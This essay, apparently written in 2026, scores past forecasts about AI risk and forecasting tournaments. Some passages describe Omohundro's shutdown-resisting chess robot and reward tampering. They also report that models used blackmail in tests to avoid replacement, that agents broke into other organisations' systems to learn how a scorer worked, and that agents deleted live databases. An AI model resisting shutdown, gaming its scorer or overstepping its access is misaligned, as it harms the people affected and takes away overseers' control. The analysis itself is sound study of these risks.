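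No one in 2009 knew how to build a machine with human-level intelligence, as the risk theorists admitted in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010). The biologists of 1975 had particular experiments to restrict, and had already paused some of them, but an AI researcher in 2009 who took the long-term danger seriously had no dangerous experiment to stop.

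These arguments give good grounds for thinking that human-level AI was not close, but they don't show that people would keep control of it once it arrived. Even on timing, past failure is weaker evidence than it seems. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* failures, and with no other information, it puts the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts at *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If each of the 53 years from 1956 to 2008 counts as a failed attempt at human-level AI, the chance of success in the next 20 years is 20/74, or 27 percent.

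The rule is crude, because a year of research in 2009 involved far more people and computing power than a year in 1956. The 27 percent is also an estimate only for human-level AI, which need not lead to an intelligence explosion or a loss of control. But anyone who thought human-level AI very unlikely within two decades needed evidence beyond the field's past disappointments.

### A lost bet on chess, and a kinder review of Warwick

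After Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, Drew McDermott, who taught AI at Yale, told his introductory class that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. Deep Blue won the following year, which alarmed Krauthammer, and McDermott (1997) admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that he and many others "have been proved wrong".

McDermott then explained Deep Blue better than Krauthammer had. Commentators said it showed no intelligence because it searched through moves blindly. McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not intelligent, and that each neuron in a grandmaster's brain is as blind as a chess program. His argument fits language models well, since each step inside them is simple arithmetic. He rated Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent, because it contained a great deal of knowledge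 about one narrow subject but could not even hold a conversation about the game it had just won.

McDermott's predictions were less accurate. He saw "no big breakthroughs on the horizon", though he allowed that some might come, and described neural networks as one more tool that worked some of the time. That was a fair description in 1997 and remained so for more than a decade. He also thought that computers might well seem alive before they seemed intelligent, because the same computing power would run sensors, wheels and grippers. Fluent conversation came well before capable robots, so McDermott and the popular writers overestimated how soon robot bodies would matter.

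Researchers' reactions to Warwick also varied more than Colton's comparison with astrologers suggests. Alex Andrew, who had worked on learning machines since the 1950s, reviewed a revised edition of Warwick's book, which included a scenario in which machines might hunt people for sport, for the cybernetics journal *Kybernetes*. Andrew (1999, *In the Mind of the Machine*) was generally sympathetic and expected most people in AI and computing to be so too. His guess about his colleagues is weak evidence, as is Colton's, but his own sympathy shows that not everyone in the field ridiculed Warwick.

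Andrew thought Warwick was "jumping the gun" in expecting machines to organise a takeover soon. Warwick's forecast depended on comparing a machine that could grow indefinitely with a human brain that could not. Andrew replied that rebel machines would instead face people working together with loyal machines, which made a takeover less likely. Companies now use AI models to monitor other AI models for much the same reason, though this only works if the monitors are loyal.

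Andrew worried more about dangers that did not require machines to rebel. In 1999 he wrote that people might use intelligent machines in their own conflicts, tolerate harmful side effects for short-term benefits, or come to depend on a machine that seemed reliable until an unforeseen bug appeared. His example was the millennium bug. His list fits the wars and outages of the following decades better than Warwick's hunting machines do.

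### How researchers changed their minds

About five years after the panel, Selman revisited its conclusions in a talk. He recalled that the general feeling in 2009 was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Researchers had found warnings from outside the field alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Since then, he said, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

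Selman gave machine perception as the main reason. After more than fifty years, computers were starting to see and hear, so the older methods of planning and reasoning finally had input to use. The improvement came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but it had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. He also noted that researchers had not predicted this, and that many had moved away from neural networks.

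The researchers on the panel knew the method that would change their field, and some had helped to develop it, but they misjudged what it would do at a much larger scale. A minority of AI researchers were right about the method. The roboticist Hans Moravec had long argued that AI mainly needed better hardware, and Selman counted the success of deep learning as evidence for that view.

Selman's own list of open problems quickly became outdated. He doubted whether machines could acquire common sense, and gave the example of a sentence in which a large ball crashes right through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A person knows at once that "it" refers to the table, although grammatically it could also refer to the ball. Current language models handle such sentences easily.

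Researchers' opinions kept changing, and many senior researchers later endorsed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found as the Singularity Institute, quotes the statement in *The Problem* to support a much more pessimistic position. The researchers' change of mind is good evidence that they were comfortable in 2009 because progress was slow, since their comfort faded once progress became fast. It doesn't prove that the risk theorists were right about extinction.

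### Vinge and the thirty-year forecast

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A critic had complained that AI enthusiasts were always thirty years from success, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Of the risk theorists' predicted dates that are still open, this is the most precise.

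The thirty years given in Vinge's abstract ended in March 2023 without a machine that surpassed people at everything. On a strict reading, the forecast missed that deadline. His wider window has four years left, so neither it nor the outcome he predicted can be judged yet. His forecast looks far more plausible now than it did to the 2009 panel.

He also described what the world would look like if he was wrong, which few forecasters do. In that case, hardware power would start to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Some very powerful machines would result, but nothing would ever "wake up". Hardware did not level off, so this sign that he was wrong did not appear.

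Vinge's forecast of the cause has held up in part. He based his dates on the trend in hardware and expected the software to need many false starts, which describes what happened better than a sudden insight would. He also imagined researchers surprised by their own system, protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". Training does consist of adjusting parameters, the numbers inside a model, and developers do find abilities they hadn't planned. But these abilities have appeared over years and across many models, rather than in one sudden awakening.

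Vinge also thought that amplifying human intelligence through better links between people and computers was very likely an easier route to superhuman ability than AI alone, but so far it has not been. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. For some years such teams beat programs playing alone, but the best programs now gain little from a human partner.

His account of motive resembles Warwick's. He suggested judging how superhuman machines might treat people by considering how people treat animals, and he said that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He published this two years before Warwick's speech, so risk theorists as well as popular writers made the comparison. It remains equally unsettled in both versions.

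Vinge expected competition to defeat any ban on advanced AI, since every advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage to whoever gets it first. He made the same argument about safety rules built into a machine, which would make it less capable than an unrestricted rival. Governments' reluctance to give up autonomous weapons fits this argument, but no government has seriously tried to ban advanced AI, so his prediction about bans remains untested.

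### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro dealt with motive in much more detail. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared early in 2008, argued that almost any advanced AI would protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers took steps to prevent this. The abstract calls these tendencies "drives". Omohundro did not predict when such AI would arrive.

In March 2008 Omohundro presented the argument in a ten-minute talk at a conference on general-purpose AI. The previous speaker had joked that the audience might rather hear about chess machines than military robots. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could be dangerous, because it would resist being switched off, break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

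Suppose a robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible, and it expects to win 1,000 more. If it thinks it has a 1 percent chance of being unplugged today, it expects to lose ten wins by doing nothing. Barricading the door might take only as long as winning five games, so the robot gains by doing it. Nobody gave it a wish to live, but being unplugged would reduce its wins. If its goal also gave weight to its owner's wishes, barricading the door might no longer be worthwhile.

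Omohundro also argued that an AI would make itself into an agent that calculates like this. His reasoning starts with a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will pay for each move and end up back where they started, with less money. In his view, an AI that studied its own program would notice and remove weaknesses like these circular preferences, and in the limit it would behave as a perfectly rational economic agent.

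Armstrong and colleagues raised several objections to this step. People are not perfectly rational, and many don't try to be, so intelligence alone does not create the drive to be rational. An agent that someone could exploit in theory may lose very little in practice, so it has little reason to change. It might also avoid turning its values into a formula because it expects to lose some of them for good.

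Evidence from 2026 supports the objections to the argument about economic rationality. Claude Mythos 5 made excuses for attacks that it called wrong when asked, which a perfectly consistent agent would not do. But inconsistency did not make the model safe, so the argument matters less than either side supposed.

The outcome Omohundro predicted held up in part. Models have resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid replacement, and agents have broken into other organisations' computers, but neither happens as regularly as he implied when he wrote that the robot "will" do these things. The cause he gave also held up in part. Agents do take such steps because doing so helps with a task, but no agent first rebuilt itself as a rational economic agent.

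Omohundro's talk contains a prediction that was better about motive than the one that made it famous. If designers tell the chess robot to maximize a counter of the games it has won, it can stop playing chess and increase the counter directly. Omohundro compared this to experiments in which rats with wires in their brains' pleasure centres pressed a button and refused food. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to find out how a scorer worked were more like the rats than the robot with the barricade. Omohundro thought designers could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of what they wanted in the world. That has proved very hard because training can only reward what someone can measure.

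Another reason to take the argument seriously, according to Armstrong and colleagues, was that critics kept proposing easy ways around it and the theorists kept finding flaws in them. This is modest evidence, because the theory's own defenders judged the fixes.

### Yudkowsky's hits and misses

Yudkowsky's main early statement on the subject was a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 academic book. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) described one path to disaster, in which researchers gradually combine methods that work, without deeply understanding how the whole system works. They believe the system will be friendly, but this belief is as vague as early researchers' belief that their programs would be intelligent.

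The first half of that description held up, because it fits the way companies build language models. The second half is less accurate, because companies now test for harmful behaviour and publish what they find. It is harder to say whether they still overestimate their models' friendliness. We don't yet know whether the final outcome, a global catastrophe, will happen.

The same chapter gives a good example of how training can go wrong. Someone trains a network to recognise smiling human faces and uses it to define an AI's goals. The AI works well while it is weak, because it can only produce smiles by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, which the network rates just as highly. Nothing on that scale has happened, but AI developers are now familiar with systems that score well on a measure without doing what it was meant to encourage.

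Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists completed in 1942 by slowly piling up uranium and graphite. If each self-improvement leads to 0.9994 more on average, one improvement produces about 1,700 and the process dies out. If it leads to 1.0006, the process can continue indefinitely. Reactors with these two ratios would look almost identical to their builders until the reaction started. The comparison uses the same test as whether *r* is above 1, and it explains how slow research progress could precede a fast explosion. It doesn't show whether AI is near such a threshold or how long each round of improvement would take.

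Yudkowsky warned against expecting machines to have human emotions, such as Agent Smith's disgust with humanity in *The Matrix*. He wrote that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. He was right that machines would harm people without hating them, but he did not foresee machines that learned from human writing. These can imitate disgust, panic, loyalty and self-deception, and sometimes act accordingly. His warning has therefore held up only in part, although nobody knows how alien these systems are internally.

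Yudkowsky was less accurate about how people would build AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design features and mental architecture that would make a machine benevolent, as if its makers would choose each part. In the 2006 draft he compared early researchers' faith in neural networks trained by backpropagation to alchemy. Backpropagation works out how to adjust each number in a network to reduce its error. He was criticising the belief that such networks would be intelligent without anyone understanding why. That was a fair criticism of the reasoning, but the method worked anyway, and developers still use it to train language models.

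In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson, an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, collects the parts that have held up worst. Yudkowsky tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team with a few deep insights and not much computing power. When Hanson pressed him, he suggested that economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, doubling about every two and a half hours. Hanson put more weight on computing power and on how much knowledge a system contained. His view fits what happened better, although he wasn't imagining anything like deep learning.

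Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a similar criticism in a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky. He said that the early writing on self-improvement relied too much on a powerful abstraction and took too little account of how messy such abstractions become in the real world.

### The nanotechnology date

Yudkowsky's clearest miss was about molecular nanotechnology. In an essay last updated in 1999, he guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected people to misuse it and destroy the planet unless superintelligence came first. He was more confident than Joy, whose date for the breakthrough was 2020, and both were wrong. Soon afterwards he and his colleagues guessed that their own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, most probably around 2008 or 2010, but their institute never built such an AI.

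Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was only about twenty when he set the nanotechnology date. He tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. He also warned that the forecast about his own AI was a guess and depended on funding. Few people would want to answer for every opinion they held at that age, and most never published theirs.

Garfinkel accepts that the example may be unfair but still finds it informative, because Yudkowsky had thought hard about the subject and the belief closely resembled his later one about AI. In both cases he expected an emerging technology to kill everyone soon, and was much more confident of this than other people were. A forecast still counts as part of a forecaster's record after they disown it, though disowning it can show that they have learned something.

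Yudkowsky's youth is a good reason to give his nanotechnology date less weight. But he was 29 or nearly 29 when he debated Hanson, so that debate is better evidence about his judgment. Garfinkel says that he picked examples that count against Yudkowsky and that a complete review would be more favorable to him. His list therefore can't be used to calculate a success rate, for the same reason that a list of Kurzweil's hits can't.

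By 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues had become more careful about dates. They wrote that nobody could be very confident that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades, but that nobody could rule it out either. Their reasons for not ruling it out included better learning methods, faster hardware and enormous collections of data. They still suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, and said that most of the field agreed. This was one of the few large questions that risk theorists and AI researchers both got wrong, though better software has also mattered.

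### Bostrom's early papers

Bostrom's early work is harder to score, because much of it consists of definitions and thought experiments. The paperclip machine comes from a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, which LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* cites as a source. It illustrates the claim that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could do great harm without hostility. That claim can be checked, and on a small scale it has held up. Whether such a machine would take over everything within reach is not yet settled.

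Bostrom gave a different cause in a 2004 paper. If AIs compete and copy themselves, the ones that put most of their resources into reproduction will become the most common, whatever their designers wanted. No population of AIs has yet evolved freely for long enough to test this. In 1998, Bostrom also argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, which ends in about 2033. Like Vinge's forecast, this one looks much more plausible now than it did in 2009.

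### The three groups compared

Each grade in the table is for a group's own position, so a group that doubted a claim gets a good grade if the claim failed. If a group's members disagreed and only some were right, the grade is "held up in part". "Said nothing" means none of the works scored so far addresses the claim.

| Claim | Popular writers | AI researchers | Risk theorists |
|---|---|---|---|
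| Self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion | Not yet settled | Not yet settled (doubted it) | Not yet settled |
| Machines outrun people within days of starting to improve themselves | Failed | Held up (doubted it) | Failed |
| People lose control of AI on a large scale | Not yet settled | Not yet settled (doubted it) | Not yet settled |
| Machines do harm without hating anyone | Held up in part | Held up | Held up |
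| Machines resist being switched off | Held up in part | Said nothing | Held up in part |
| People use AI to commit crimes | Held up in part | Held up | Said nothing |
| Makers can't fully explain what their machines do | Held up | Held up | Held up |
| Losing machines that people rely on does serious harm | Held up | Held up | Said nothing |
| Machines gain broad abilities from huge amounts of human writing | Said nothing | Held up in part | Failed (expected a small, hand-designed program) |
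| Dates that have already passed | Held up in part | Failed | Failed |

The second row counts from when machines began to help build better machines, so Yudkowsky could raise the same objection to it as a defender of Berglas could. Popular writers get a slightly better grade in the last row mainly because Krauthammer's "decades" is vague, so the grade is not a sign of skill. Armstrong and colleagues found no visible difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions of when AI would arrive.

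The groups differ sharply over crime. The AAAI panel imagined what people would do with better versions of existing tools, and asked for defences in advance. The risk theorists focused on machines that act on their own goals, so they wrote little about criminals using obedient ones. Among the popular writers, Porter came closest to discussing criminal use, but he was mainly interested in what his virus would demand for itself.

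The pattern is reversed for resistance to being switched off, where the early risk theorists did better than the AI researchers. The panel's report discusses loss of control only in general terms, whereas Omohundro explained why a machine with no survival instinct might still protect itself. The Terminator films showed the same behaviour without this explanation. Omohundro also had expertise in machine learning, so he could be counted as an AI researcher, which would credit that group with the explanation.

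AI researchers did best on the question of whether AI would learn from human writing, although most of them did not expect it to. In 2009 three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, argued that simple methods with enormous amounts of text often beat elaborate methods with less. They were writing about tasks such as translation and did not predict machines that could hold a conversation or write software. A year later, Yudkowsky and colleagues cited their article as one reason AI might arrive sooner than expected, but did not consider what a machine might pick up from the text besides ability.

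## How much weight the record gives to whose intuitions

Popular writers, AI researchers and risk theorists each got something right that another group missed. One way to decide how far to trust each group next time, based on probability theory, is to compare how likely its record of hits and misses would be if it had skill with how likely that record would be if it were guessing.

Suppose 80 percent of a skilled group's claims come true, and 50 percent of an unskilled group's. A group of unknown skill makes five independent claims. The first four come true and the fifth does not. The probability of that record is 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8 percent, for a skilled group and 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, for an unskilled one. The record therefore favours skill by about 2.6 to 1. A reader who began with a 20 percent chance that the group was skilled should now put it at about 40 percent, so the group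 is still more likely to be unskilled.

Now suppose all five claims come from one film plot. Anyone who believed the plot would have made all of them, so they are hardly separate tests. If we count them as one correct prediction, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and the reader's confidence rises only from 20 to 29 percent.

Each independent hit multiplies the odds of skill by 1.6 and each miss multiplies them by 0.4, so one miss cancels almost exactly two hits. A record would need about twelve hits in fifteen claims to favour skill by 18 to 1. The popular writers made far fewer than fifteen useful claims. Many of their hits score 1 for surprise, such as Warwick's forecast that a computer would match some human thinking abilities. An unskilled group would get those right as often as a skilled one, so they don't change the odds. Several of the other hits repeat Good or Kaczynski, so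 they aren't independent.

A forecaster's skill also probably varies with the type of question, though the example treats it as a single quantity. Joy extended a trend in computing power fairly well but was badly wrong about molecular machines, so his average accuracy would be a poor guide to either sort of question.

Probabilities allow a finer test, called calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about three in ten of the events they call 30 percent likely will happen. The popular writers gave almost no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Joy called one breakthrough "quite likely" and Warwick called a takeover "possible", but any score based on those words would depend on the numbers the scorer chose for them. The same goes for the AI researchers on the 2009 panel.

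### The 2022 tournament

More recent forecasters have recorded numerical predictions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament had 172 questions and 169 participants, a mix of experts in the relevant subjects and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the first 38 questions to be settled.

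Four of these concerned what AI would be able to do. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many school and university subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

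The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. If AI had missed the gold medal, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005, which is almost perfect. One bad score doesn't show that the superforecasters were poorly calibrated, since an event with a 2 percent chance should happen about one time in fifty.

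All four surprises went in the same direction, and the same improvement in language models lay behind them. Counted as one surprise of typical size, they favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 2.8 to 1. If the questions were independent, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

The experts were more accurate on AI, but across the whole tournament the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on hydrogen. Their better AI scores may partly reflect a general optimism about how fast their own subjects will advance.

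A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse. The gap between their accuracy and the median participant's was as large as the gap between the bottom 3 percent of a field and its middle. But individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it was still not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

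### Why good scores don't settle the question of catastrophe

The same people disagreed widely about the long run. By the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their views on long-term risk. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, had said he expected this in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. People who disagreed about extinction had made similar forecasts about the next two years. They differed over two questions on which a benchmark score from 2024 provides little evidence: whether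 anyone could align advanced AI with human values, and whether governments and companies would hold back from using risky systems.

Karger also warned against assuming that the truth lies somewhere between the groups. Nobody knows how well people can tell a chance of one in a hundred from one in a million, because such events happen too rarely to show which forecasters are bad. The participants were also self-selected. Three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and the most worried experts may have preferred to spend the fifty hours working on the dangers.

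### The expert panel and the public

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a newer project by the same institute that puts forecasting questions to 339 experts every month. LEAP uses "expert" broadly, as only 63 of the 277 who answered the second survey, in August and September 2025, were computer scientists. The others were economists, people in industry and staff of policy research organisations.

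That survey, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), asked about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar reward. The experts gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve one, or contribute substantially to a solution, by 2027. Superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public gave similar answers. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If that counts as a success, a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.81, and expertise brought no visible advantage. Some people gave low forecasts for a reason unrelated to AI, which is that the rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and awarding the prize.

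AI researchers did no better when asked to predict a year. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the following 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they promise within six months tends to arrive in six to 18.

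This evidence is useful, but it comes from a single period in which AI advanced unusually fast. Anyone who habitually predicts early dates looks skilled in such a period, though the same habit would have looked foolish in the 1970s. The leaders also have products to sell. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

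The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* allows a direct comparison with the public. It reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used METR's measure of how long a software task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, with length measured in human working time.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI is as likely as not to complete eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
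| Longest task AI will complete at that rate by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Share expecting AI to have a good effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Share expecting AI to make people worse at forming relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year. The superforecasters had predicted slower progress than the experts in 2022, but they had evidently learned from their misses and now expected eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts did. A reader who remembered only that superforecasters underestimate AI would have adjusted the superforecasters' new forecasts in the wrong direction relative to the experts'.

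Some of the panel's questions are also easy to misread. The median expert in the survey predicted that most of the panel would agree by about 2050 that human-level AI existed. This is a forecast of the panel's opinion as well as of when the technology will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier revised its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected to how it had reported a question of this type.

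### Forecasts that ran for decades

Most of the popular fears were about a future much further off than a forecasting tournament can cover, so the evidence for them is the record of past futurists. The two people who have reviewed that record most carefully disagree. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at prediction if we don't pick only those famous for being right. In response, Karnofsky judged the record of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "fine", and thought that today's forecasts about AI were more careful than theirs. Luu chose well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and judged their record quite bad. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he took this as evidence against present efforts to foresee humanity's long-run problems. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* is a reply to Luu that focuses on his criticism of Karnofsky.

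Much of the dispute depends on how often a guesser would have been right, which neither of them knows. Asimov got about half his predictions right. If a guesser would have got one in ten of them right, then five hits in ten favour a forecaster who is right half the time over the guesser by about 165 to 1, but if the guesser would also have got half of them right, the same record is no evidence of skill. Arb's five-point scale for surprise is a rough attempt to make up for the missing rate, but somebody has to assign the points long after the event.

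*Futurism's Track Record* gives its author's impression, from reading many old predictions, that futurists have been far better than educated opinion at predicting what would become technically possible. They often set their dates too early, though, and showed little ability to predict social consequences. This pattern fits the popular fears rather well, but the author wanted a systematic survey and did not have one.

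### Whom to believe

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and came away afraid that it was wasting its promise on a technology that didn't exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he writes that he was obviously wrong. He had reasoned that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. They weren't preparing, and he concludes that they are worse at prediction than he had thought. The people he met had staked their careers on AI, and some members of the same circle have since made good short-term forecasts. He now gives their strange-sounding predictions much more weight, although he still doubts many of them.

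A survey of people with similar views gives him some support. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 forecasters, most of them fairly new to AI. Half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would end extremely badly. Their median forecasts for 2025 were almost exact on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and a little too high on the fifth. They did worse on what happened outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annual revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also thought 2 percent of Americans would name advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. Forecasters who expected human-level machines soon were no more accurate than the others.

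However, the rule "trust those who took AI seriously early" includes too many people. Warwick took AI very seriously in his 1995 speech, and the publicity for his 1997 book said that robots could match human intelligence by 2007. Yudkowsky took AI seriously in 1999, when he also expected nanotechnology by 2010. Matthews names people who became influential, but a conference has many other attendees. The people he names were right that AI would matter a great deal and improve quickly. Whether it will cause a catastrophe is a separate question, and Matthews acknowledges that his 2015 acquaintances disagreed about it.

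Some of the people who bet early on large language models also helped to make their prediction true. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj points out that Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, helped to invent the training method that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Amodei then pushed for much larger models while many colleagues doubted that they would work. henryaj's complaint is moral, and he allows that all this might have happened anyway. But their involvement also affects how much their success should make us trust their intuitions. Betting early on these models took judgment, but the prediction came true partly because they helped build them.

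A reader could instead trust specialists. Many of the popular predictions counted as correct were too vague to be proven wrong, and McDermott explained Deep Blue better than Krauthammer did. Engineers also know details that determine whether a feared event is possible, such as which backups an agent can delete. In the 2022 tournament, the average probability experts gave to the AI progress that later occurred was more than twice the superforecasters' average.

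But specialist knowledge is mostly knowledge of how things work now, so it can mislead when a method changes. In *On being wrong about AI*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls thinking in 2014 that somebody should be able to build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying, and so he talked himself out of a guess that turned out to be right. Learning theory also made specialists more confident in the wrong answer than an amateur who didn't know the theory. In the comments below the essay, Misha Belkin says that the theory, as researchers understood it in 2010, suggested that such progress should have been impossible in the foreseeable future.

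Garfinkel's essay on deferring to Yudkowsky suggests ignoring people's general reputations and judging only their arguments and scored forecasts. Yudkowsky's record is the best case for this rule. He was right about indifference and wrong about nanotechnology, so his reputation alone is weak evidence for his next claim. The rule is hard to apply because most readers can't check a technical argument, and a careful reader in the 1960s would have preferred the Dartmouth group's reasoning to Dreyfus's. Scored forecasts exist mainly for questions that settle within a few years, and good scores on those don't show who is right about extinction. The rule still does better than the other two on any question with a measured record. On other questions, following it mostly means staying unsure, which readers may find unsatisfying but is probably correct.

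In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, Aaronson said that superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. He now counts this as a mistake, but even in hindsight he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. Yudkowsky had expected progress to come from a revolutionary insight, not larger neural networks. Kurzweil's expectations were closer to the truth, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson could not believe the method behind them was sound. Peter Norvig, one of the Google researchers who had argued for learning from huge amounts of text, likewise writes in a comment that he finds Kurzweil's reasoning thin but trusts Kurzweil's predictions more than his own.

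Aaronson is right that nobody had a method for predicting chatbots, but he had less excuse for accepting "thousands of years" as the cautious answer. Joy and Vinge had both extended the trend in computing power, and Laplace's rule gave a 27 percent chance of human-level AI within twenty years. Either method would have made human-level AI within a few decades a serious possibility, even though neither could predict what a machine would do. Aaronson now largely agrees, saying that he had asked for proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from those who predicted none.

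Aaronson's lesson doesn't always apply, because predicting no change was one of the two simple rules that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat. Many questions there were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which "no change" is usually a good guess. It's a bad guess for anything already growing quickly, as computing power was throughout the years when he was undecided.

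### What to do with a new fear

The groups are useful for different parts of a fear, so it helps to split the fear up before asking anyone about it.

| Question | Whom or what to consult | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Could it happen? | Popular writers and risk theorists for ideas, specialists to check them against real systems | Treating a specialist's surprise as proof that it can't |
| What would cause it, and why would the machine do it? | Risk theorists' arguments, then experiments and investigations of real incidents | Taking the motive from a film |
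| When? | A measured trend, or the median of many forecasters | Giving a year for something that still needs an invention |
| How likely is it? | People with scored forecasts, for the next few years | Treating anyone's figure for extinction as a measurement |

In an invented example, a newspaper columnist warns that AI agents will lock hospital staff out of patients' records within three years because the agents will come to resent taking orders from doctors. The outcome is possible, since agents have already destroyed live databases. A hospital's own engineers can say whether an agent's login gives it access to the backups. Resentment is probably the wrong cause, since no investigation has found it behind an incident, and a mistaken deletion would do as much harm. Knowing how many hospitals give agents this kind of access, and how fast that number is growing, would help in judging the three-year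 prediction.

A probability needs a more specific question, such as whether, before the end of 2029, ten or more hospitals in one country will each lose their records for over a day because of an agent's action.

AI models have become good at forecasting, and it is easier to put that question to one of them than to a superforecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the best models as roughly level with top humans on its test. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that the human scores date from 2024 while the models keep improving. In a newer contest without that problem, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer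 2026 Results*).

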